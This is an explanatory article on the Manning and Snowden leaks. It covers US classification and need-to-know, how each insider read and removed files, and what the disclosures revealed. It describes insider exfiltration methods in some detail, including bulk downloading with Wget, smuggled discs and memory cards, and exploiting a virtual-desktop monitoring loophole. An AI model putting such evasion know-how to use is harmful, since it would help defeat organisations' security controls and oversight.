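# The Snowden and Manning disclosures and privileged technical insiders

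## Who were Manning and Snowden, and what is a privileged insider?

The Manning and Snowden disclosures were two very large releases of secret US government documents. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, gave journalists files on the agency's surveillance programmes. The government had vetted both, given them accounts on its classified networks and expected them to use those accounts every day, so neither had to break in from outside.

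### The two people

Manning, born in December 1987 and then known as Bradley, entered the Army in October 2007 and trained as an intelligence analyst. She reached a base near Baghdad in October 2009 with a TS/SCI clearance, which covers Top Secret material and specially restricted intelligence called sensitive compartmented information. Her job was to turn reports from many sources into maps, charts and assessments for her brigade's commanders. Between February and April 2010, aged 22, she sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, according to AFP's *WikiLeaks source Chelsea Manning set to be released* (2017). Nearly all of them were Army reports from Iraq and Afghanistan (482,832) or State Department cables (251,287). The Army arrested her in late May 2010 (AFP gives July, when the military moved her to a jail in the United States). She left prison on 17 May 2017, after President Obama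 cut short her 35-year sentence. Since then she has run for the Senate, spent most of a year in jail for refusing to testify about WikiLeaks, and published a memoir. Police arrested her at protests in New York in April and September 2026.

Snowden, born in June 1983, took a technical support job at the CIA in 2006 and resigned in 2009. He was never an NSA employee. The computer company Dell hired him in 2009 and placed him at NSA sites, first in Japan and from March 2012 in Hawaii. In spring 2013 he moved to another contractor in Hawaii, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. That May, aged 29, he told his supervisor he needed epilepsy treatment, then flew to Hong Kong. He gave his files to the journalists Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras, Ewen MacAskill and Barton Gellman, and The Guardian and The Washington Post published the first articles in early June. He flew on to Moscow on 23 June,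 after the State Department had cancelled his passport, and he still lives there. Vladimir Putin made him a Russian citizen by decree in September 2022. In October 2026 his lawyer told the news agency TASS that Snowden's wife and children were going through the ordinary citizenship procedure, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

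How much Snowden took is in dispute. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number of documents he removed from NSA networks at more than 1.5 million. Investigators estimate that he gave Greenwald and Poitras far fewer, between 50,000 and 200,000.

The committee's summary is the fullest short statement of the official case against Snowden, but it is better evidence of what officials concluded about his use of the network than of his character. Committee staff worked on it for two years and visited his last two workplaces in Hawaii, but they did not interview Snowden, his co-workers or his supervisors. They spoke instead to intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. Snowden answered that the committee's work was "rifled with obvious falsehoods", and pointed to Gellman's criticism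 of it. A longer version released in December 2016 contained evidence against two of the summary's charges, that he had overstated his Army injuries and lied about his schooling, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) noted.

### Timeline, 2009 to 2013

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Snowden leaves the CIA in February and joins Dell, which assigns him to an NSA facility in Japan |
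| October 2009 | Manning arrives in Iraq |
| 3 February 2010 | Manning sends WikiLeaks the Iraq and Afghanistan reports |
| 5 April 2010 | WikiLeaks publishes a video, from Manning, of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad |
| About 10 April 2010 | Manning uploads the diplomatic cables |
| Late May 2010 | The Army arrests Manning |
| July to November 2010 | WikiLeaks and partner newspapers begin publishing the war reports and the cables |
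| March 2012 | Dell moves Snowden to Hawaii |
| April to July 2012 | Snowden starts copying files. Some officials date his first downloads to April; the House Intelligence Committee dated the mass downloads to the middle of the year |
| March 2013 | Snowden leaves Dell for Booz Allen Hamilton |
| May 2013 | Snowden flies to Hong Kong |
| 3 June 2013 | Manning's trial opens |
| 5 June 2013 | The Guardian publishes the first article based on Snowden's files |
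| 9 June 2013 | Snowden makes his name public |
| 30 July 2013 | A military judge convicts Manning of most of the charges |
| 1 August 2013 | Snowden leaves the Moscow airport with temporary asylum |

### How the United States keeps its secrets

American officials grade secrets by the harm a leak could do. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in December 2009, information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level.

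A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read classified information. The same order also requires a need-to-know, meaning that the person's job must require that particular secret. A soldier with a Secret clearance who repairs radios in Kansas formally has no more right to read a Secret cable from Paris than a civilian has.

Information about intelligence sources and methods is subject to further restrictions. Agencies divide sensitive compartmented information into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, so even a person with the highest clearance sees only the compartments they have been admitted to. For example, the marking on the House Intelligence Committee's longer report, *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), has "Top Secret" followed by codes for human spies, intercepted communications (including an especially restricted part of them) and satellite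 imagery. Another code lets only the agency that supplied the material decide whether to distribute it further, and a final one bars foreigners from reading it.

Classified documents travel on networks kept separate from the public internet. SIPRNet carries military and diplomatic material up to Secret, JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence, and the NSA has its own internal network, NSAnet. Manning had access to both SIPRNet and JWICS at her workplace in Iraq, but the war reports and cables she sent to WikiLeaks came from SIPRNet. Snowden took his documents from the NSA's networks.

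Need-to-know is hard to apply on a network. When secrets were kept in filing cabinets, a custodian could ask a visitor why he wanted a folder. With a shared database, someone decides once who gets an account, and that account gives access to everything in it. In the statement that Manning read to her court-martial in February 2013, she described the short captions that diplomats put on State Department cables to control who received them. The most restrictive, NODIS, limited a cable to named recipients. Another, SIPDIS, released it to anyone with access to SIPRNet, so the official who released the cable decided the need-to-know question in advance for every later reader. A cable marked SIPDIS could not also carry a caption limiting its distribution.

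Manning's work concerned eastern Baghdad, but she could also read cables unrelated to it. In early 2010, people in a WikiLeaks chat room were talking about a banking dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, so she searched the cable database for material on the dispute and found a cable about it.

Many of the people inside this system work for private companies such as Dell or Booz Allen Hamilton. They go through the same clearance process as officials, work in the same buildings and use the same networks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted about 4.9 million clearance holders in October 2012. About 1.4 million held Top Secret clearances, and roughly a third of those were contractors. A contractor can change employers and stay at the same agency, as Snowden did in Hawaii.

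### Why sharing widened after September 11, 2001

These databases were deliberately open. In January 2000 CIA officers learned that two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had met with others in Malaysia, and that Mihdhar held a US visa. The agency did not get the two men onto a watchlist until August 2001, when both were already in the United States. On September 11 they helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. The official commission on the attacks concluded in 2004 that agencies had held pieces of the plot without putting them together, and recommended replacing "need to know" with "need to share". That December Congress passed a law that created a Director of National Intelligence over the separate agencies and ordered them to build common ways of sharing information on terrorism.

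The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan also encouraged wider sharing of information, since a brigade's analysts might need a report that another unit had filed the year before. The military's main reporting database for the two wars held more than a hundred types of report, and thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used it. Manning told the court that she had "unlimited access" to it, and that her superiors expected an analyst to look everywhere for information. In late December 2009 Captain Steven Lim, her brigade's intelligence officer, emailed his whole section, including Manning, a link to the State Department's database of cables and told them to use the cables in their work. Snowden's post also came from the effort to share information. In Hawaii, Dell made him lead technologist for the NSA's information-sharing office.

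There was a good case for broad access. An analyst who may open only the files already known to be relevant will miss connections nobody has made yet, as happened before the September 11 attacks in 2001. But broad access also meant that a very large number of people, some of them junior and most of them never likely to leak anything, could each reach an archive that would once have filled a building.

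### The three powers of a privileged insider

Broad access to files is only part of what a leaker needs, and the word "access" tends to hide the rest. Three powers are worth keeping apart:

- **Reading** many files, including files that the person's own work does not require.
- **Removing** files from the network, onto a disc, a drive or an outside connection.
- **Going unnoticed** while doing either, for instance by altering the records of who did what, by acting under a colleague's name, or by holding a job in which copying files in bulk looks like ordinary work.

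A privileged insider is someone with legitimate access who holds at least one of these powers to an unusual degree. The term is broader than "privileged user", which in computer security means a person whose account can do what ordinary accounts cannot, such as opening other people's files, changing permissions or moving data off a network. The most common privileged user is the system administrator, who needs such an account to keep the computers running.

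Manning's access mainly let her read files. She had an ordinary analyst's account, which showed her more than most soldiers could see. She copied files onto rewritable discs and carried them out of the office, though her post gave her no special right to do so. The computers in her section could write discs, and she had been trained to keep backups on them. She also had no way to hide what she did on the network. By her account, the discs with the war reports lay labelled and in the open, and she never concealed having made them. She went undetected for months because nobody was checking. The Army found out only after she confided in an online acquaintance, Adrian Lamo, who got word to investigators.

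Snowden at times had all three powers. The House Intelligence Committee found that he used his access as a systems administrator to search co-workers' personal drives, that he removed an enormous number of documents, and that he obtained colleagues' security credentials "through misleading means". Someone else's credentials can open files closed to the borrower's own account, and they put the other person's name in the log. Snowden disputes the finding about credentials. He said in January 2014 that he had never stolen passwords or tricked "an army of co-workers", while the NSA told Congress that he had deceived one colleague into sharing a key. Whichever account is right, his role as an administrator allowed him to read other users' drives and move files in bulk.

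Snowden administered systems for Dell, then became an analyst at Booz Allen Hamilton, a job he took to reach more documents. Officials have usually called him a system administrator, while Snowden has said that he was an infrastructure analyst, whose task was to find new ways into internet and telephone traffic. Each description fits one of the two jobs.

An organisation can remove each of the three powers separately. It can restrict reading by splitting up databases, though this would reverse some of the information sharing that followed 2001. It can disable disc drives, which would have blocked Manning's method but left her able to read just as many cables. It can also employ fewer administrators and automate their work, so that fewer people hold a combination of powers like Snowden's, but this would do little about an analyst in Manning's position.

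## How did Manning obtain the files, and what did they show?

Manning used ordinary software to copy the files from databases she was allowed to open. Lawyers later argued for years about one of the copying programs, because a computer crime charge depended on it.

### The workroom and the cable database

Manning worked the night shift at Forward Operating Base Hammer, in a temporary sensitive compartmented information facility, a closed room for handling intelligence. Her desk had two SIPRNet laptops, an Alienware and a Dell, which she shared with Sergeant Chad Madaras, who worked days. Special Agent David Shaver of the Army's computer crimes unit later examined both. According to a summary by the journalist O'Brien (2011) in *Witness*, Shaver testified at a pretrial hearing in December 2011 that their USB ports were disabled, so a memory stick would not have worked, but that both laptops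 could burn discs.

Discs were ordinary equipment in that room. Madaras testified that analysts saved their work to discs or a shared drive because the shared computer was slow and technicians had to wipe it several times, according to CounterPunch, whose reporter also wrote for Manning's support network. eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* reported that analysts loaded music, films and games from Iraqi street markets onto the secret network. Captain Casey Fulton, one of Manning's supervisors, testified that there were too few supervisors to watch everyone all the time, according to Silicon UK's *Army's Lax Security Highlighted In US WikiLeaks Hearing*.

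The diplomatic cables were in a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy. According to Courthouse News, Charlie Wisecarver, a former chief technology officer of the State Department, told the court-martial that the database came from a programme the Defense Department led after September 11, 2001 to share State Department reporting more widely. The programme began in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became Net-Centric Diplomacy in 2006. Its purpose was to put "information for the war fighter" on SIPRNet. The defence said at least a million people could open the cables. Wisecarver could not confirm that number, but he said 20,000 employees at the State Department alone could open them.

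Analysts at Hammer could open the database without a password, using a link that Captain Lim had emailed to his section. Shaver admitted at the 2011 hearing that he had not known this, or that superiors had told analysts to read the cables.

### How the files left the room

The fullest account of the copying is Manning's February 2013 statement to the court, which she read when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. The journalist O'Brien (2013) transcribed it in *Transcript*. Manning copied the war reports first, exporting them from the military's reporting database in late December 2009 and early January 2010. She exported a month of reports at a time while she did other work, and each country's reports took about a week. She then compressed them to fit on one disc, which she said she meant only as a backup for days when the network failed.

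On 8 January she put the disc in her cargo pocket, left at the end of her shift and copied the files to her own laptop in her living quarters. She returned the disc at the start of her next shift. Later she moved the files to her camera's memory card, and she took the card with her when she flew home on leave on 23 January.

A blizzard kept her at her aunt's house in Maryland for much of that leave, and she said she decided there to offer the reports to a newspaper. She called The Washington Post and talked for about five minutes with a woman who said she was a reporter. The woman said the paper might be interested, but senior editors would have to see the material first. Manning did not think the woman took her seriously. She also called The New York Times and left a phone number and an email address on an answering machine, but nobody replied. She considered going to the offices of Politico,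 a political news site, but the snow made travel difficult. On 3 February she uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks through Tor, software that hides a user's location.

Manning was probably thinking about publication before she left Iraq, which complicates this account a little. Investigators later found the memory card at her aunt's house, and Shaver decrypted a file on it that held about 91,000 reports from Afghanistan, 400,000 from Iraq and a note to whoever received them. The note advised waiting about three months to publish, to protect the source. Manning said she had drafted it for The Washington Post, and it was dated 9 January, the day after she took the disc out.

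WikiLeaks did not acknowledge the reports. In mid-February, back in Iraq, Manning sent it the cable about Iceland's banking dispute, which it published within hours. She took this as proof that the upload form worked. Around 21 February, she sent the helicopter video, which a colleague had found on the shared drive.

In March she began to use Wget, a free program that automatically downloads pages from a list of web addresses. She downloaded it on an unclassified laptop, moved it to her SIPRNet machine on a disc and saved it in her documents folder. On 7 March she used it to download the Guantánamo files. From 28 March to 9 April she ran several copies in the background to collect the cables, and on 10 April she took the cables to her quarters on a disc and uploaded them.

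In court, Manning described labelled discs left in the open. In May 2010, however, she had told Adrian Lamo that she used to bring in a disc marked something like "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write files over it. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different discs. The Army Court of Criminal Appeals also found in its 2018 opinion (FindLaw, *United States v. Manning*) that in March 2010 she asked Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks, to help her move around SIPRNet anonymously. US prosecutors later charged that Assange had tried to crack a password for her and reported having no luck.

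### What the forensic examiner found

The Associated Press (2011) reported that Shaver's 2011 testimony was the government's first hard evidence linking Manning to the published files. He found a damaged spreadsheet on the Alienware computer. One sheet listed about 10,000 cables, each with the Wget command to download it. Another listed cables from March and April 2010 and had the number 251,288 in its top corner. WikiLeaks had 251,287 cables, one fewer, so the spreadsheet fits Manning's statement that she began a second download on 3 May to bring the collection up to date. She said this second file was corrupted, and Shaver did find a corrupted file of about 10,000 cables that WikiLeaks had never published. The appeals court wrote that the larger file was the corrupted one and that Manning could not upload everything, which is hard to reconcile with the quarter of a million cables WikiLeaks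 had.

For the Guantánamo files, Shaver rebuilt the download commands, ran them himself and compared the results with the files on the WikiLeaks site. He also used network records to measure the scale of the copying. He counted about 800,000 connections between Manning's workstation and the State Department's server from March to May 2010, and testified at the trial to more than 149,000 in a single day. The judge, Colonel Denise Lind, asked whether a person could do that without software. "Maybe if they were really dedicated, ma'am," Shaver answered. "They'd be clicking a lot." The government estimated the rate at 1,000 files an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. At that rate, the whole collection would have taken about ten and a half days, which agrees with Manning's dates.

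The defence went through the gaps in Shaver's evidence in the cross-examination recorded by O'Brien in *Transcript*. Shaver had recovered more than 100,000 deleted cables from the Dell, but he could not date them or tie them to Manning's user account. He did not know whether soldiers shared passwords, and he had not analysed the other computers in the room in the same way. Doubts about who had copied the files mattered much less once Manning told the court that she had done it.

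### Did Wget make authorised access unauthorised?

Manning admitted sending the cables but denied committing computer fraud to get them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer to obtain classified information. It defines that phrase as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Manning's job entitled her to open the cables, so prosecutors had to find another limit she had crossed.

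The prosecutors first argued that Manning had opened the cables for a forbidden purpose. Lind ruled before the trial that the law covers limits on access to information, not on its use. The prosecutors then changed their theory, according to *Supplement to Petition for Grant of Review* by Manning's appeal lawyers, Hollander, Ward and colleagues (2018). They now argued that she had bypassed the ordinary way of reading cables by adding unauthorised software that could harvest them quickly.

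Witnesses disagreed about what "unauthorised" meant in that workroom. Florinda White managed the list of approved software for the Army's intelligence computers. Her *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), a statement that both sides accepted, took the strict view that any program not on the list was unauthorised. Wget was not on it. Nobody had requested it, so her office had never reviewed it, and she could not say whether it would have passed. Manning had also agreed in writing to keep unauthorised software off SIPRNet.

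Other testimony described a looser practice. Shaver said Wget had no certificate of approval, but that lacking one did not make a program forbidden. According to O'Brien's (2013) *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013*, he agreed that Wget is not a hacking program and does not need administrator's rights, and neither he nor Madaras knew of a specific ban on running programs from the desktop. Captain Lim and another supervisor testified that nobody at the outpost checked what analysts installed, although Lim said he had not given Manning permission. Jihrleah Showman, who supervised Manning for two months, had her install a chat program without authority, according to PBS's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills*.

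The Army had neither approved Wget nor banned it by name. The written rule barred Wget along with every other program not on the approved list, but the unit seems to have ignored the rule for everyone.

Lind convicted Manning on this charge, which covered 75 of the cables, and the appeals court agreed in 2018. The court based its argument on the word "so" in the law, which it took to mean "in that manner". On this reading, a person who may see a document still breaks the law by obtaining it in a way the rules forbid. Manning had used Wget to bypass the State Department's web portal and contact the server directly. The judges wrote that the case would have presented "a different issue" if Manning had clicked through the portal 75 times.

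Manning's lawyers replied that Wget only does quickly what a user may do by hand, and that two federal appeals courts had refused to give the word "so" that much weight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says it argued in a brief that breaking a written policy on software is not a computer crime. It also helped the defense that the State Department's analyst had found no sign that Manning used tools to defeat the firewall.

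The Supreme Court has since taken a view closer to theirs. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed into the database. The majority read the word "so" in the statute as referring to obtaining information through a computer the person may use, not to the manner or circumstances of the search. That reading removes the main support for the Manning ruling, though the justices left open whether a written policy can limit access.

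### The Baghdad video

WikiLeaks published Manning's material over about a year and a half, mostly together with newspapers.

| Material | Manning sent it | WikiLeaks began publishing | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad helicopter video | About 21 February 2010 | 5 April 2010 | One recording of 39 minutes |
| Afghan war reports | 3 February 2010 | 25 July 2010 | About 77,000, of some 91,000 received |
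| Iraq war reports | 3 February 2010 | 22 October 2010 | 391,832 |
| State Department cables | 10 April 2010 | 28 November 2010 | 251,287, completed in September 2011 |
| Guantánamo files | 8 March 2010 | 25 April 2011 | More than 700 |

In March 2010, WikiLeaks also published an Army report on WikiLeaks itself. It did not use Manning's papers on Iraqis detained for printing a pamphlet, and it never released the videos she sent of a deadly American airstrike in Afghanistan.

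An Apache helicopter's gunsight camera recorded the Baghdad video on 12 July 2007. The crew fired on a group of men in a street after mistaking a camera for a weapon. Two of the men, the photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and the driver Saeed Chmagh, worked for the news agency Reuters. When a van stopped to pick up the wounded Chmagh, the crew asked for permission to fire again, received it and hit the van. About a dozen people died, and two children in the van were wounded. On the soundtrack, the crew congratulate each other, and one blames the children's injuries on whoever brought them to a battle.

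The Army had investigated in 2007 and cleared the crews. Its investigators said some of the men on the ground had carried weapons, including a grenade launcher. WikiLeaks released the full recording with a 17-minute version under the title "Collateral Murder". Critics objected that the short version highlighted the cameras but not the weapons, and left out the fighting in the neighbourhood that morning.

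Reuters had reported the killings at once, officers had shown its editors a few minutes of the recording in 2007, and the journalist David Finkel had quoted the crew's words in his book *The Good Soldiers* (2009). But the military had not released the recording, although Reuters had asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act. By publishing it, WikiLeaks let the public watch the attack on the van and judge the Army's finding.

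### The Afghan and Iraq war logs

The war logs are short reports that soldiers filed after an event such as a bombing, a firefight or an arrest. WikiLeaks worked with The Guardian, The New York Times and Der Spiegel on the Afghan logs, which the three publications had several weeks to read. The Guardian found 144 incidents in which coalition troops had killed or wounded civilians, 195 of whom died. Many were shootings of drivers or motorcyclists who came too close to a convoy, and few had made the news. The reporters also found records of Task Force 373, a secret American unit that hunted people on a kill-or-capture list, and of insurgents firing heat-seeking missiles at aircraft.

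Some reports contained claims that Pakistan's intelligence service was helping the Taliban. Much of this information came from Afghan informants who had reasons to blame Pakistan, and the newspapers warned readers about that. President Obama said the documents contained no issues that were missing from the public debate on Afghanistan. He was largely right about the issues, but the documents also described individual deaths that the debate had missed.

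WikiLeaks withheld about 15,000 of the Afghan reports for review, but the ones it published still named some Afghans who had helped coalition troops. In response to the criticism that followed, it used a computer program to remove names and other identifying words from the Iraq logs, which left many reports hard to read.

The Iraq logs record 109,032 violent deaths from 2004 to 2009, and soldiers classed 66,081 of the dead as civilians. In July 2010 the military had quietly posted a total of about 77,000 Iraqi dead on a website, without details of the incidents, although American commanders had often said that they did not count bodies.

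Iraq Body Count, a British-based project that records civilian deaths from press, hospital and mortuary reports, used those incidents to check its own list. Its researchers searched their database for each event in a sample of the logs, comparing date, place and number killed. From the share of deaths with no match, they estimated that the full logs contained about 15,000 civilian deaths the project had not recorded, which would have raised its total from roughly 107,000 to 122,000. Most of these deaths came from incidents that killed one to three people.

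The figure is an estimate from a sample, and it depends on deciding when two brief reports describe the same event. Researchers at Columbia University compared the two sources independently in 2013 and found the same pattern. The largest attacks nearly always appeared in both, while most single killings in the logs had no clear match. The logs also have large gaps. They contain no civilian deaths from the two battles of Falluja in 2004, for which Iraq Body Count recorded more than 1,200. Soldiers also recorded the people killed in the Baghdad video, including the two Reuters men, as enemies.

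The logs also revealed Frago 242, an order about torture that American commanders in Iraq issued in June 2004. (A frago, or fragmentary order, is a short change to existing orders.) The order told troops who learned of Iraqis abusing other Iraqis to make an initial report and investigate no further unless headquarters told them to. A second order in 2005 kept the reporting requirement but still left investigation to the Iraqis. Journalists counted more than 1,300 reports of abuse by Iraqi police and soldiers, including beatings, burns and electric shocks. Many of the reports end with a note that no investigation is necessary.

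Human rights groups had described torture in Iraqi custody for years, and in November 2005 American troops found starved and beaten prisoners in an Interior Ministry bunker. That month General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that every American soldier who saw abuse had a duty to stop it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld corrected him, saying the duty was to report it. But the order itself was new to the public. The Pentagon responded in 2010 that Iraq was sovereign and that its government was responsible for investigating its police.

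### The State Department cables

The cables are messages between Washington and 274 embassies, consulates and missions, most of them sent after 2004. More than half were unclassified and about 6 percent were Secret. The Guardian, The New York Times, Der Spiegel, Le Monde and El País chose which cables to write about and removed names that could endanger people. WikiLeaks then posted the edited texts, only 220 of them on the first day.

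Many of the stories were about what governments said in private. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia had urged the United States to attack Iran. Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, had promised an American general that he would keep claiming American airstrikes as his own. A directive sent in Hillary Clinton's name in 2009 asked diplomats to collect the credit card numbers, passwords and biometric data of United Nations officials.

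Some of this confirmed what others had already worked out. In June 2010, six months before the cable on Saleh's promise appeared, Amnesty International had published photographs of American missile parts from a strike in Yemen. The directive on UN officials was a surprise. Manning thought the cables might embarrass the government, and in court she called them the only set of files she had not been certain was harmless.

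The largest claim made for the cables is that they helped start Tunisia's uprising. They described the family of President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali as close to a mafia, and one recounted a dinner at his son-in-law's house with a pet tiger and dessert flown in from Saint-Tropez. The Tunisian site Nawaat posted a set of the cables on 28 November 2010. On 17 December Mohamed Bouazizi, a street seller in the poor inland town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials seized his goods. Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. *Foreign Policy* soon asked whether this was the first WikiLeaks revolution, and Amnesty International counted the cables among the catalysts.

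The leaked cables may have encouraged some Tunisian protesters, but the evidence doesn't show that they started the revolt. They were published before the protests, and the government was worried enough to block sites that carried them. But the protests began over work and police humiliation, in a region that had little to do with diplomatic reporting, and trade unionists, Facebook videos and Al Jazeera spread them. People in a mining district had risen up over jobs in 2008 without any leak. Tunisians also already knew about the corruption of Ben Ali's family, in more detail than the ambassador did. The new information was that American diplomats privately agreed with them, which may have made Ben Ali look weaker.

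### The Guantánamo files

The Guantánamo files are military assessments of nearly all the 779 men who had passed through the prison since 2002. Each gives a prisoner's history, the case against him and a judgement of his risk and intelligence value. When Manning offered them in March 2010, her contact at WikiLeaks doubted they were politically significant but thought they could help the prisoners' lawyers and add to the historical record. WikiLeaks hurriedly released them in April 2011 because The New York Times had obtained a set from another source.

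Reporters found that the military had judged about 150 of the men to be innocent Afghans or Pakistanis, many of them farmers, cooks or drivers. The prisoners included an 89-year-old man with dementia and a boy of about 14 whom an armed group had kidnapped. Interrogators wanted to question an Al Jazeera cameraman about the broadcaster. Some of the evidence in the files was thin. A single Yemeni prisoner had informed on more than a hundred others, and analysts treated a common model of Casio watch as a sign of bomb training.

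The Pentagon had released the prisoners' names and many hearing transcripts in 2006, after the Associated Press sued, and lawyers and journalists had already shown that some of the men were held by mistake. The assessments added the military's own opinion, which sometimes supported that conclusion. But the assessments are poor evidence against any single prisoner because they repeat statements made under torture or by informants whom the interrogators distrusted.

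### How the unredacted cables became public

WikiLeaks and the newspapers had planned to release the cables gradually and with names removed, but two mistakes ended the plan. In the summer of 2010 Assange gave David Leigh of The Guardian the whole archive as an encrypted file on a WikiLeaks server, together with the password. The file stayed among WikiLeaks' data. When the site was under attack that winter, supporters copied its contents to many other computers. The copies included the encrypted archive, under a file name that meant nothing to outsiders.

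In February 2011 Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding published a book about WikiLeaks that included the full password. The Guardian said that Assange had described the arrangement as temporary. WikiLeaks said that Leigh had broken an agreement to keep the password secret. The arrangement could be temporary only in the sense that WikiLeaks could delete its own copy of the encrypted file. The password would still open every other copy.

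For six months few people connected the book with the file. On 25 August 2011 the German weekly Der Freitag reported that both were in circulation, without saying where. WikiLeaks had begun publishing cables far faster, releasing more than 100,000 within days. Readers soon matched the password to the file, and on 1 September the website Cryptome posted the decrypted archive. WikiLeaks put the whole collection on its own site on 2 September without removing the names of diplomats' confidential sources. It argued that governments and intelligence services could already read the cables, so the people named in them needed to be able to as well. Its five newspaper partners condemned the decision in a joint statement and said it could endanger those people.

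## How did Snowden copy so many NSA documents?

Snowden, like Manning, mostly used simple downloading tools to collect files that his clearance already let him read. He began copying in bulk in the summer of 2012, while working as a system administrator for Dell in Hawaii, months before he took the Booz Allen Hamilton job that the first news reports described. The Dell job gave him a way to take files off the network and a routine reason to move them.

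Most of the public evidence comes from the House Intelligence Committee and Snowden, who distrust each other. The committee's staff based their review on the NSA's reconstruction of the breach, and censors blacked out some technical passages before its release. Snowden gave his own account in a memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019). The blog Electrospaces compared the two accounts in a critical *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019). They differ over his motives and honesty but describe much the same method.

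### From the CIA to the Kunia tunnel

Snowden's first jobs gave him little access to documents. In 2005 he got a Top Secret clearance to work at the reception desk of a University of Maryland language centre. He then installed software at the CIA for a contractor, and in August 2006 the agency hired him for an entry-level job maintaining its voice and data systems. It sent him to Geneva in March 2007. In the public parts of its review, the House Intelligence Committee described repeated quarrels with his managers there but did not mention any copying of files.

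The NSA approved Snowden for a technical support contract in April 2009, after checking the database in which agencies record clearances. About three weeks after that check, the CIA added an entry to his record. The description is redacted, but the entry led the CIA to refuse him access in 2010, when Dell tried to move him to a contract there. The NSA missed the entry because it had already done its check. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known.

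In Japan, Snowden maintained the NSA's local systems at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo, and helped connect them to the CIA's. He says he also designed a system that sent backup copies of files to headquarters. His later supervisor at Booz Allen wrote in The Cipher Brief that an administrator in such a post could access workstations, servers, shared drives and the inner workings of some databases. But the post did not let him search the calls and emails that the NSA intercepted.

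Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012. Most of the NSA's staff there had just moved to a new building, but the technical support workers stayed in the Kunia tunnel, a former underground aircraft plant. He ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and moved large numbers of files between servers for other employees to use. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, later acknowledged that the Hawaii station had weaker security than the NSA's Maryland headquarters, as MPR News reported in *NSA: Snowden didn't act alone*.

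### Gathering the files

The committee dated the start of the mass downloading to 12 July 2012. A few weeks earlier, a software update that Snowden installed had crashed servers at several NSA sites. He added a senior executive to the angry email exchange that followed and was reprimanded. The committee emphasized this timing, while Snowden wrote that he had gone looking for proof of mass surveillance because of suspicions he first had in Tokyo in 2009. Both accounts could be true. The July date shows that he was copying files eight months before Clapper's testimony to Congress in March 2013, which he has called his breaking point.

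Snowden downloaded the documents with Wget, which Manning had also used, and a similar tool called DownThemAll. He sometimes wrote short scripts to list the web addresses for the tools to download. If an internal site numbered its pages in order, for instance, a script could collect them all. The committee found that none of his methods needed advanced computer skills. It also found that the NSA already provided both tools to administrators on its classified networks, whereas nobody had approved Manning's copy of Wget.

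Officials told NPR (2013) that the memos, slides, reports and court orders Snowden leaked had all been in a file-sharing area on the NSA's internal website, where analysts read and discussed them. Anyone with a TS/SCI clearance could open the file-sharing area. One of Snowden's duties was to move especially sensitive documents from there to somewhere safer.

Lonny Anderson, the NSA's technology chief, said in an interview reported in SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it* that Snowden's work included moving documents to a part of the network where the agency could tag them. The tags would let the NSA track who read and shared the documents, partly to catch people who copied them improperly. Snowden used the transfers as what Anderson called "cover for action" and repeatedly copied data from the system as he worked.

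Snowden's memoir describes a more elaborate collection system. He began by saving items from the bulletin boards where NSA sites posted their news. After a complaint about how much storage space this took, he offered to share the collection with his colleagues, and his boss approved an automatic version, which Snowden named Heartbeat. It searched NSAnet, JWICS and the networks of the CIA and FBI for new documents and kept full copies, so that staff in Hawaii would still have them if the cable to headquarters failed. He wrote that nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists came through Heartbeat.

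The committee did not mention Heartbeat in the public parts of its review, and censors removed two passages after its description of the downloading tools. So outsiders can't tell whether the scraping was part of an approved project that Snowden misused or something he did separately. The committee did record that in 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more than most people's and asked what he was doing. The colleague might have stopped him then, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

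### Getting the files out of the building

The NSA logged what its staff did on ordinary desktop computers connected to the network. In late August 2012 Snowden asked instead for a full desktop computer used only to access a virtual computer on a server. Such machines were common in Hawaii at the time because the NSA was replacing its equipment, so he needed no special approval. The committee called the set-up a loophole and found no evidence that the NSA had known about it. Censors removed the explanation of how he used it.

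In his memoir, Snowden wrote that he found an old Dell computer in a forgotten corner and told people he was testing compatibility. He used the computer to search and sort the files, then copied them to tiny memory cards, each of which could take eight hours to fill. He carried the cards past the guards in a sock, in his cheek or at the bottom of a pocket. At home he moved everything to a single encrypted drive.

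### The move to Booz Allen

Snowden also tried to get a job as an NSA employee. In September 2012 he took a test for Tailored Access Operations, the unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. According to the committee, he passed because he had found the questions and answers among the documents he had copied. The unit offered him a job at about $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000.

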